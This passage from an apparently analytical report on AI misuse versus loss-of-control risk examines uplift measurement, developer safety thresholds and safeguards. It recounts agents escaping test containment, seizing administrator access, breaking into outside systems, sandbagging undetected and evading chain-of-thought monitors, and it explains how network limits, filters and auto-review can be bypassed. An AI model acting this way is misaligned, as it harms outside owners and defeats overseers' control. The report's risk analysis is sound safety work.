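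Similar behaviour had appeared during training. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. A person would probably have reported that the files were missing. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, without success, to attack the software service to get online. Four days later, another agent needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it.

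In another training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward for completing the task, which made it more likely to try something similar. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the model behind most of the intrusion.

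### Why developers train for persistence

Developers have a strong commercial reason to train models not to give up. A customer who asks an agent to fix a bug in a large program wants it to keep trying even after several repairs fail. An agent that stops at every obstacle needs a person to supervise it, which defeats the purpose of delegating the work.

An attacker benefits from the same training. Defences work partly by wearing intruders down, and an agent that tries one route after another does not get bored or discouraged. The attacker still has to get past the model's refusals, but once a model accepts a task as legitimate, as Claude did when GTG-1002 posed as a security firm, it works as persistently for the attacker as it would for any customer.

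Unintended behaviour can come from the same source. If a developer rewards only the finished result, a model gets full reward for breaking in to produce it and none for honestly reporting that the task is impossible. Tasks with no legitimate solution are the worst case, because a model can earn a reward on them only by breaking the rules. Developers try to remove such tasks, but OpenAI considers it difficult to catch them all in training runs of this size.

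Persistence is partly a capability and partly a propensity. A model needs the capability to keep track of a plan for two days and recover from errors. Continuing after the permitted options have run out is a propensity, and a developer could in principle train the model to stop and ask instead. In practice, it is hard to decide when the model should stop, because users sometimes want it to find an unexpected shortcut. Even a model that had learned to respect every limit its user set would offer little protection against misuse, because a criminal would not set any limits.

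## How the requirements and the tests differ

Tests for misuse measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it. Tests for loss of control measure what the model can do without human help and whether it would cause harm unprompted. A model can look harmless on one of these measures and dangerous on another.

### Uplift and unaided performance

Uplift matters for misuse because people can do a lot of harm without AI. If a criminal could get the same result with a search engine, the model has added nothing.

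Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that every uplift study measure how well people do a task with ordinary tools, how well the model does it alone, and how well people do it with the model. The model's own score shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its answers.

The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In the expert case, security professionals try to break into a network. In the novice case, beginners attempt a long task. The model explains each step well but loses track of the plan, so the beginners have to keep track of it themselves.

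| | Expert case | Novice case |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 70% succeed | 5% succeed |
| People with the model | 72% succeed | 35% succeed |
| The model alone | 60% success | 3% success |
| Uplift in percentage points | 2 | 30 |
| Uplift as a ratio | 1.03 | 7 |

The model in the novice case is far more dangerous than the one in the expert case when judged by uplift, but the ranking reverses when they are judged by unaided performance. The next table shows which conclusions follow from each kind of result.

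| Result | Tempting conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts gain little from the model | The model can do little alone | No. It succeeds 60% of the time in the expert case |
| Novices gain a lot | The model could do the task alone | No. It succeeds 3% of the time in the novice case |
| The model does badly alone | It adds little for people | No. Novices gain 30 points from a model that scores 3% |
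| The model does well alone | It adds a lot for experts | No. They gain 2 points from a model that scores 60% |
| The model does well alone | It adds a lot for novices | Usually, if it accepts the task and they have the testers' tools |
| Novices with the testers' tools gain almost nothing | The model does badly alone | Often, unless they used it poorly or it held back |

Strong unaided performance is a warning sign that a model could help novices, because they can hand it the whole task and not interfere. A beginner with a 5% chance of breaking into the network could give the job to the model from the expert case and succeed about 60% of the time. That would be an uplift of 55 percentage points, even though experts gain only 2.

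The 2-point figure could also mislead a misuse assessment, because a success rate doesn't show how many networks are attacked. A professional who attacks ten networks a month would break into about seven. If the same person used the model to attack 1,000 networks, it would break into about 600. A score of 3% doesn't rule out loss of control either. If a model could make 100 attempts without anyone noticing, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance would be lower, because a model's attempts tend to fail for the same reasons.

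Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, and give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny. The ratio works well for novices but poorly for experts. If experts already succeed 70% of the time, their ratio can't exceed 1.43, so no model could bring it to 5.

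Small uplifts are also very hard to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95% chance of finding the smallest effect that matters, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. By the standard formula for comparing two success rates, detecting the uplift would take about 40 people per group in the novice case and about 13,400 experts per group in the expert case, which is more than any developer could recruit. A test of a model's unaided performance needs no participants, and testers can repeat it overnight.

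### How far each actor has to go

Uplift depends on the person as well as the model. CSIS explains this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder is the expertise, money, access and other resources the actor can use to reach it. AI can supply resources the actor lacks. A high gate means the outcome is hard to achieve, not that it is especially bad.

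In the expert case, the professionals already had most of what the task required, and the model mainly duplicated it. The beginners in the novice case started with little of it. CSIS therefore recommends separate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

A model acting alone is one more actor, with an unusual mix of skills and resources. It may have an expert's technical skill and broad permissions inside its developer's network, but no bank account or body. A loss-of-control test has to give the model the tools and permissions it would have in use, or the result may not apply to that use.

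CSIS wants evaluators to record, among other things, the human interventions and physical constraints that remain. The fewer steps people still have to do, the more closely an uplift trial resembles a test of what the AI can do without human help. The two are already similar for much of cyber offense, where the whole operation takes place on computers, but they still differ greatly in biology, where someone has to do the laboratory work.

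Biology also has some of the best trials with people. In one that CSIS describes, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with the model would have been 54%, not 94%. That is still a large uplift, but it applies only to writing the protocol.

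In another trial, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a procedure with several stages. The result suggests that better written plans did not lead to much better laboratory work, but it doesn't show that the models added nothing. If the trial had two equal groups and 5% of the people without a model succeeded, it would have detected a fivefold increase about 95% of the time but missed a doubling nearly 80% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that, to support a claim of safety, researchers directly test whether the effect is too small to matter instead of relying on the lack of a significant difference.

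### Trials with people and attempts to defeat refusals

Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large trial with human participants can take months, while new models appear much faster. They suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores and running full trials only as spot checks or when the estimate is worrying. This method would need a separate fit for each kind of user and task. Benchmarks mostly measure unaided performance, and the two invented cases show that unaided performance can be a poor predictor of uplift when the users change.

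Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. These tasks may leave out the hardest part of a real attack, such as staying hidden from the police or obtaining a restricted material.

The other part of a misuse test is trying to defeat the model's refusals. A dangerous skill helps a criminal only if the criminal can get the model to use it, and people have found many tricks, known as jailbreaks, for doing so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

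But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. That figure is too high for a real service, where other safeguards may block the answer and the company may close the account. Even so, a jailbreak test that counts single requests understates what an attacker who keeps trying could do.

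Vaccaro and colleagues object that jailbreak testers usually stop as soon as the model produces something dangerous, without finding out whether a user could act on it or could have found the same information elsewhere. Evaluators therefore need an uplift trial to establish how much harm would follow, as well as a jailbreak test to establish who could get the model's help in the first place.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can in principle assess misuse of an existing model, but only if they are better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous work out of it. If they try every route an attacker might use and still fail, an attacker would probably fail too.

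Evaluators can gain an advantage by using versions of a model that the public can't get, such as one without safety training or one trained specifically for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model or the developer releases it for download. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators could probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not well-funded states, and that the 2024 tests did not meet the condition.

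### Unprompted behaviour, sandbagging and test awareness

In loss-of-control tests, evaluators have no attacker to outperform and must instead determine what the model itself could do. Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that observing the model's behaviour is not a reliable way to do this. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not know how to draw it out.

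GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain class of software flaws when first tested on a security benchmark. Other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. For misuse, testers' failure to find a model's full abilities matters only if attackers could do better. For loss of control, it could matter even if attackers couldn't, because a misaligned model might find uses for its abilities that no human had discovered.

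The model could also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide its abilities. This threatens a loss-of-control test more than a misuse test, because criminals can't use a skill that the model hides from everyone, but a misaligned model could still use it. The exception is a model that sandbags only when it recognises a test, because it would still help a real criminal.

As a remedy, Barnett and Thiergart considered training the model on examples of the dangerous task until it shows its full ability. This can work for known kinds of software flaw, but it fails for methods no human has discovered, because nobody has examples to train on.

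Uplift studies that measure people alone, the model alone, and the two together offer a modest extra check for sandbagging. In the novice case, people and the model together did seven times as well as the people alone and nearly 12 times as well as the model alone. They may simply complement each other, but a model that sandbagged when tested alone and helped people normally would produce the same pattern, so a gap that large needs an explanation. The check can't detect a model that holds back in both settings.

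OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) contains the clearest recent evidence that sandbagging is possible. When researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. Astra controls that text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Because the researchers asked for the deception, the result shows that Astra can sandbag undetected but not that it tends to. Even so, a chain of thought with nothing incriminating in it no longer rules out sandbagging.

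Tests of unprompted behaviour aim to measure a model's tendency to misbehave. They usually use a honeypot, a situation in which the model could misbehave and has some reason to think it would get away with it. OpenAI built one from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, and checked whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

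The improvement is large, but finding no attempts in honeypot tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that would misbehave in 3% of such situations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without a single attempt. The result also depends heavily on the situation. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, attacking the software of people unconnected with its task more often. Astra may have learned to leave its test environment alone without learning the broader rule.

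OpenAI also ran both models through a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the other model. Most of that drop probably reflects better behaviour, in line with OpenAI's other tests. Some could reflect misaligned behaviour that the monitors missed, given what the researchers found about Astra's reasoning.

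Test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, weakens all of these results. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass every honeypot it recognises. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that honeypots can reveal misalignment but can never provide strong evidence of alignment. This difficulty applies to the newer Claude models, which attacked less in replays of the July incident but remarked more often that they were being tested.

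In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart complained that evaluators lacked even a theoretical approach to measuring a model's propensities. Developers now measure how often a model misbehaves in particular situations and compare one model with the next. This is progress, but nobody has found a way to get from these rates to a guarantee about new situations.

Evaluators also have less need to prove that a model lacks cyber skills, because the strongest models clearly have them. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the highest cyber threshold in its safety policy. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Once a model has such skills, the argument that it is safe must rest on its propensities and safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators were least able to assess propensities, so their argument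 matters more now than it did in 2024.

Their warning about timing has also held up. A developer can test for misuse after training and keep a dangerous model private, but a misaligned model could do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. OpenAI now requires an alignment test before staff can use a model such as Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

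In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the capability threshold at which its policy then required a detailed case about misalignment risks. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage instead of relying on that judgment.

### Thresholds in the developers' policies

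The largest developers have safety policies that specify which capabilities trigger extra precautions. The table compares how three developers' current policies and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treat the four shared capabilities.

| Capability | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Thresholds for uplift and for unaided attacks; the highest covers misuse and misalignment | Misuse | No threshold of its own | Own category |
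| Persuasion | Own category, mainly about misuse, with no thresholds yet | Misuse | No threshold of its own | Own category |
| Acquiring resources | Example in the highest loss-of-control tier | No level of its own | No threshold of its own | No category of its own |
| Working alone for long periods | Loss of control, and part of the highest cyber tier | No level of its own; assessed as part of other risks | Part of a threshold for misaligned AI | No category of its own |

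One of OpenAI's two overlapping policies, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

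Both conditions describe unaided performance, but they also matter for misuse, since a criminal could supply the general goal. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that a model at this level needs safeguards against both malicious users and its own unauthorised actions. Its position was less clear in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the new version, read the lower High threshold as requiring safeguards against misuse but only "probably" against misalignment.

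In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of that framework, but OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing Critical threshold in September.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and Europe. Its middle cyber tier covers uplift to small organisations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Its top tier repeats the Critical threshold. This order is reasonable, because a model that can attack hardened targets on its own would also help a small group that lacks that ability. But a model could reach the middle tier without being close to the top one, as in the novice case.

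OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers combine skill at long tasks with the ability to evade monitoring. In the top tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is escaping control. One of the examples is the ability to acquire resources against active countermeasures. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except those for self-improvement, so they are a less settled guide to its decisions than the cyber tiers.

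The framework's approach to persuasion is even less developed. It defines harmful manipulation mainly through campaigns such as influence operations and election interference, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Such monitoring makes sense for propaganda, which needs an audience, but it would come too late if a model persuaded an engineer to weaken a safeguard before release. The loss-of-control tiers do, however, take account of deception.

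Google DeepMind separates the two risks most sharply. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places cyber offense and harmful manipulation under misuse, and groups misalignment with the automation of AI research. Neither cyber offense nor manipulation has a misalignment threshold. For misalignment, Google instead tracks stealth, situational awareness and the ability to do AI research. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) shows that the September 2025 version already defined manipulation by how people could misuse it.

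The classification affects whether a model gets a review before internal use. When a model reaches a misuse level, Google has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk of harm enough before releasing the model to outsiders, but not before using it internally. For the levels that concern misalignment and AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use. Google could therefore use a model with dangerous hacking skills but no unusual stealth or research ability internally without that review, even though Google's staff might give the model the access it would need to cause harm. The rules on protecting the model from theft apply in both cases.

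Google's first framework, published in May 2024, divided the capabilities differently. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy as a domain alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The framework described a model that could acquire resources autonomously as dangerous if misused. A model that rents its own servers is now a standard example in discussions of loss of control. The same ability is therefore now treated as a different risk, though it is useful to both a criminal and a misaligned model.

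Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has none for cyber offense, persuasion or acquiring resources. Anthropic says the policy covers its central measures against catastrophic risks and is not meant to be comprehensive. The company can take precautions without a threshold, as its cyber safeguards for Fable and Mythos show, but outsiders then have less to hold it to.

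The threshold for misaligned AI is unusual because it depends on a system's opportunities as well as its skill. A system reaches the threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to work toward goals autonomously and by subterfuge. The same model could be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it as a research assistant inside Anthropic. Including opportunity makes the threshold fit the conditions for loss of control better than one based on skill alone.

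Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers both misuse and loss of control most explicitly. A model that reaches this one threshold calls for a separate argument about each source of danger. The policy recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the model would not make any team of users, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also argue that its own employees could not misuse the model in this way and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

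The EU code leaves more of the detail to companies. It names four categories of serious risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies define their own risk tiers within these categories, so two companies can follow the code with quite different tests. METR (2025) publishes a template for policies based on the code, with placeholders for the parts companies have to fill in.

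Cyber thresholds also go out of date. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report based on discussions among leading AI companies, notes that new flaws constantly appear and old ones get patched. An attack that only a few experts could carry out this year may be routine next year. The uplift from an unchanged model then falls because people can do more without it, but the model's unaided performance against an unchanged target stays the same.

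### Misuse tests that harm outsiders

Testers often remove a model's safeguards, give it hacking tools and set it difficult targets to learn what a determined attacker could do with it. These conditions also provide much of what loss of control requires. The model has the capability and is less likely to refuse, and only the test environment's containment limits its opportunity.

OpenAI's agents were in this position when they broke out in July. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the intrusion.

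Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models undergoing cyber tests broke into real outside systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that the models had been given a simulated exercise, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

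Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The incidents are therefore better evidence of carelessness than of a wish to escape, though the carelessness was enough to harm outsiders once containment failed.

These models may have behaved worse because they believed they were being tested, since breaking into a simulated computer hurts nobody. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. Telling a model that everything is simulated can therefore make a misuse test more informative about its skill, but it can also make the model more dangerous if the statement turns out to be false.

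Even a well-contained test can produce something dangerous. While OpenAI was testing how well Astra could turn known browser flaws into attacks, the model discovered two unknown flaws and also used those. OpenAI had to begin reporting them to the software's maintainers, because anyone else who learned of them could have attacked real users.

Stronger isolation reduces these risks but makes the test less realistic. Real networks have outside services, real users and software that changes from day to day, and a sealed copy leaves much of that out. After the containment failures, CSIS argued that safe tests should not try to reproduce such settings perfectly and that evaluators should disclose the limitations of their results. Testers can accept some loss of realism when testing for misuse, because they can study human attackers in other ways, such as by investigating real attacks. Losing realism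 is a bigger problem when testing for loss of control, because a model can more easily recognise a test in an obviously artificial environment.

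## Safeguards that reduce one risk or both

Besides isolating a model during testing, developers can limit its skills, control who may use it, restrict where its files can go, check individual requests and actions, or shape the model's tendencies. The table shows how much each kind of safeguard helps against misuse and loss of control.

| What the safeguard acts on | Example | Against a malicious user | Against a misaligned model |
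|---|---|---|---|
| The model's skills | Leaving hacking material out of training | Helps, unless the user can train the skill back in | Helps, because the model can't use a skill it lacks |
| Who may use the model | Approving customers individually | Helps against outsiders | Helps little, because the developer still runs the model |
| Where the weights can go | Limiting the data that leaves a server | Prevents theft, but not abuse through an ordinary account | Keeps the model from copying itself out, but not from doing harm inside |
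| Requests and actions | Filters, or a second model that reviews risky steps | Helps on the developer's own service | Helps wherever the developer switches it on |
| The model's tendencies | Training it to follow instructions or to refuse harmful ones | Depends on the training, and can make matters worse | Helps, and is the main purpose of such training |

### Removing hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

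Keeping a dangerous skill out of a model reduces both risks, because neither a criminal nor the model itself can then use it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November 2026.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as its later training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security content in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

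Moonshot then compared the released model with a version whose training data still included the security material. Both had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. For each task, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, and the other version solved 90.5%.

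Moonshot's previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the removal, the next model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

A determined attacker could make up the difference by trying more times. If attempts at a task were independent and equally likely to succeed, the released model would need five attempts instead of three to match the other version's 90.5%. Real attempts are not independent, so it might need more, but extra attempts are easy to make. With three attempts at each of 1,000 similar flaws, an attacker would get about 810 working attacks instead of 905.

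The remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had predicted such a result in February. It argued that many attacks depend on reasoning about how a system works rather than remembering examples, and that an agent can look up whatever its training left out. Moonshot's figures fit this argument well, since the score more than doubled even without the security material. But they don't prove it, because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which may have learned some hacking from its own training data.

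AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But Moonshot can't filter the use of released weights or withdraw them, so a criminal may find the model more useful than a slightly stronger one with a company's safeguards.

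Other models also limit what Moonshot's decision can achieve. V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test, so a criminal who finds K3.1 Pro inadequate can download DeepSeek's model instead. Anyone with the necessary hardware and expertise could also train K3.1 Pro on the kind of material Moonshot removed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI describes the misuse risk from open models as "persistent and irreversible".

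A misaligned model can't switch to a more capable rival, and it would not normally control its own training. Removing capabilities could therefore protect against loss of control for longer than against misuse, but only if the removal went much further. A model that can exploit 81% of flaws like these is still likely to escape an environment that contains several. Even K3, which scored 33.3%, escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online.

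### What defenders lose

Security teams also use hacking skills to attack their own systems, so they can find out which flaws an intruder could exploit and repair those first. A model that can no longer write a working attack is less useful for this, even if it can still spot suspicious code.

Zhuo and colleagues consider this loss serious because AI changes which systems are worth attacking. Sophisticated attacks used to take so much skilled labour to write that criminals reserved them for valuable targets or widely used software. An agent can cheaply adapt an attack to thousands of obscure systems, and criminals can profit even if most attempts fail. Few of those systems have a security team, so their owners would benefit most from a model that tests them automatically.

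Moonshot makes a similar argument for open models, which let organisations examine old software that rarely gets a security review. Its own removal of capability reduces that benefit, because defenders lose the same 9.5 points on the company's test as attackers do. The loss is small here, but removing enough capability to stop criminals would also leave defenders with little.

Zhuo and colleagues propose building strong hacking agents but keeping them inside audited test networks, then using what they discover to train agents that can only defend. This would give defenders the knowledge without releasing the attacking agents to the public. The proposal depends heavily on containment. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in a restricted cyber test, so concentrating the most dangerous agents in such tests reduces misuse but adds some loss-of-control risk. The proposal would need much stronger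 isolation than OpenAI had at the time.

### One model under two names

Anthropic leaves the skill in place and restricts who can use it. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two products built on the same model. Fable was for general use, but an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests on certain topics, including some in cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos and initially released it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

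The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep this arrangement. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply to Anthropic for Mythos through verification programmes. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the only difference between the two is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

This approach addresses misuse more precisely than Moonshot's. A hospital's security team can get help that an anonymous customer can't, and Anthropic can withdraw access from either. But the filters also interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters cautiously and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people who use the model to write emails or analyse sales. The share could be far higher for a security team, and Hugging Face's staff had to switch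 to another company's model while responding to the July attack.

Cutting off access completely hurts defenders even more. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes Fable 5's sudden shutdown in June as an example of this dilemma, since the same tools help both attackers and defenders.

Restricting customers does little to reduce the risk from a misaligned model. The full capability remains on Anthropic's servers, and any harmful tendency left by training is present in both products. Fable's filters may block some of the resulting behaviour, but Mythos has fewer filters. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low", a judgment that Mowshowitz tentatively shares. That rating must be based on evidence about the model and its surroundings, because a list of approved customers is not evidence of how the model will behave.

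Approved customers are unlikely to be criminals, but they may give Mythos more opportunity to do harm. They want it for security work, so they may connect it to hacking tools and live networks. When AISI, a trustworthy user, tested Mythos 5 in July, the model still tried to put malicious code into a stranger's software project.

Governments can also restrict access. AsiaOne reports that China's draft export controls would ban exporting AI technology that generates or alters malware and restrict tools that use AI to find flaws. These rules could keep some tools from foreign attackers, but they would not change how a model behaves on servers inside China.

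### Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

Anthropic can enforce its restrictions only as long as it holds the sole copies of the model. A thief who took the weights could run the model without filters, and a model that copied itself to outside servers could also run without them. In either case, Anthropic could no longer monitor that copy, update its safeguards or switch it off.

Many security measures work against both a thief stealing a model and a model copying itself out. If a server could send out no more than 1 gigabyte a day, copying the 119-gigabyte open-weight Qwen model in Air and colleagues' experiment would take about four months. A larger model would take longer. Either the thief or the model could get around the limit by splitting the files among many servers, so the company would also have to monitor the total sent from all of them.

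An outsider who wants to steal a model's weights first has to get into the network, and strong passwords and staff training can help prevent that. The model itself is already inside, because the machines that run it must hold its weights. Keeping intruders out therefore helps less against the model than limiting what it can reach and what can leave the network. Those limits also help against a dishonest employee, who starts inside too.

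The July incident shows how such limits can fail. Network controls blocked one of OpenAI's agents from connecting directly to the internet, but the agent then got out through a service that supplied software to the test machines. Many of those machines shared one password for the service, and agents exploited a flaw to turn this ordinary access into administrator access. The agents were looking for test answers, but a thief or a model trying to take the weights could use a similar route.

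OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs several overlapping controls that work independently. If an intruder has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent barriers, the chance of passing all three is 0.1%. But if one stolen administrator password opens all three, the chance is 10% again. OpenAI recommends the same approach against human attackers, but says it should be applied more strictly to models because they are fast and thorough. It also wants companies to have AI agents continually attack their own systems, because small changes by staff can open new gaps.

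Weight security doesn't protect a model like K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public. It also can't stop a rival from copying a closed model's skills by training on its answers (distillation). Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best answers, according to The Decoder. The accusation is unproven, but The Decoder sees K3's weak results on cyber attacks as consistent with it, plausibly because Fable's filters would have withheld its best answers about hacking. If the accusation is true and the filters had this effect, a safeguard against malicious users also limited which skills a rival could copy.

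### Misuse filters and a model's own conduct

A filter that checks customers' requests for hacking could also detect hacking that no customer requested. After the July incident, OpenAI examined whether the safeguards on its public products, which were absent from the test, would have made a difference.

OpenAI reports results for three kinds of safeguard. Its filters against cyber misuse would have flagged the high-risk work that models produced in ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking. In auto-review, a second model checks any action that needs special permissions before the agent carries it out. This would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI also tested models in the setup its customers use, with a scaffold and standing instructions to stay within bounds. In that setup, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task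 fell more than a hundredfold compared with the simpler instructions that OpenAI gives research models in tests.

The result for the filters is less informative than it seems, because ExploitGym requires models to write attacks. A filter against hacking should flag that assigned work whether or not the agent also breaks into another company. Such a filter would probably have prevented the incident by blocking the test, but it would not necessarily have distinguished an agent doing its job from one that had gone beyond it. That distinction matters for customers who legitimately need hacking skills, because developers have to relax the filters for them.

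Auto-review is better suited to defending against misalignment, since it examines what an agent is about to do. Its value depends on what happens after a warning. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions and judges each one independently. If it only blocks the action, an agent that tries 20 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. If the first warning ends the run, the agent has a 20% chance of completing one dangerous action and less than a 1% chance of completing three. The stricter rule would make an intrusion with many stages very hard to finish, but false alarms would interrupt much more harmless work.

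OpenAI also ran these checks retrospectively, applying auto-review to recordings of agents that had never faced it and so had no reason to work around it. In a live run, an agent might have looked for another way around a blocked action, as it did when its internet connection was blocked, or it might have given up. The recordings can't show which, and OpenAI already knew that these runs contained an attack. A fair trial would apply auto-review to new runs, most of them harmless, and count both the attacks it missed and the legitimate work it blocked.

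The hundredfold reduction is stronger evidence in this respect because it comes from new runs. It suggests that the models' misconduct depended heavily on their instructions, as one would expect of careless agents pursuing a test result. A model determined to escape might ignore the same instructions. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It attributes the setup to ChatGPT in one passage of its report and to its coding agent Codex in another, so it is unclear which product the figure applies to.

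Even a large reduction leaves some risk. If agents attacked outside systems in half of all runs, a hundredfold reduction would cut the rate to 1 in 200. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks would still expect about 50 attacks. Ordinary customers rarely set tasks as tempting as ExploitGym's, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower.

Standing instructions give weaker protection against misuse. A criminal who runs a downloaded model can delete them, and one who uses a company's service can try to override them with a jailbreak. The filters and auto-review work against both criminals and misaligned models as long as the developer runs the model and keeps these safeguards on. OpenAI's findings therefore support using production safeguards inside the company wherever the work allows it. Some tests require switching the safeguards off, so OpenAI is also rebuilding its test environments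 on the assumption that a model may take over part of them.

### When alignment helps the wrong person

Another kind of safeguard is training that tries to change what the model is inclined to do. This is the most direct remedy for misalignment, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that it can increase the danger of misuse. Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents with general intelligence. They accept that a misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, but argue that an aligned one could be a capable and dependable assistant to people with terrible aims. They conclude that many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

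Training that made a model more honest with its users and better at following their intentions would help a company's accountant, but it could also help people who misuse the model. For example, the operators of GTG-1002's spying operation had to check Claude's findings because they were unreliable, and such training would have saved them time.

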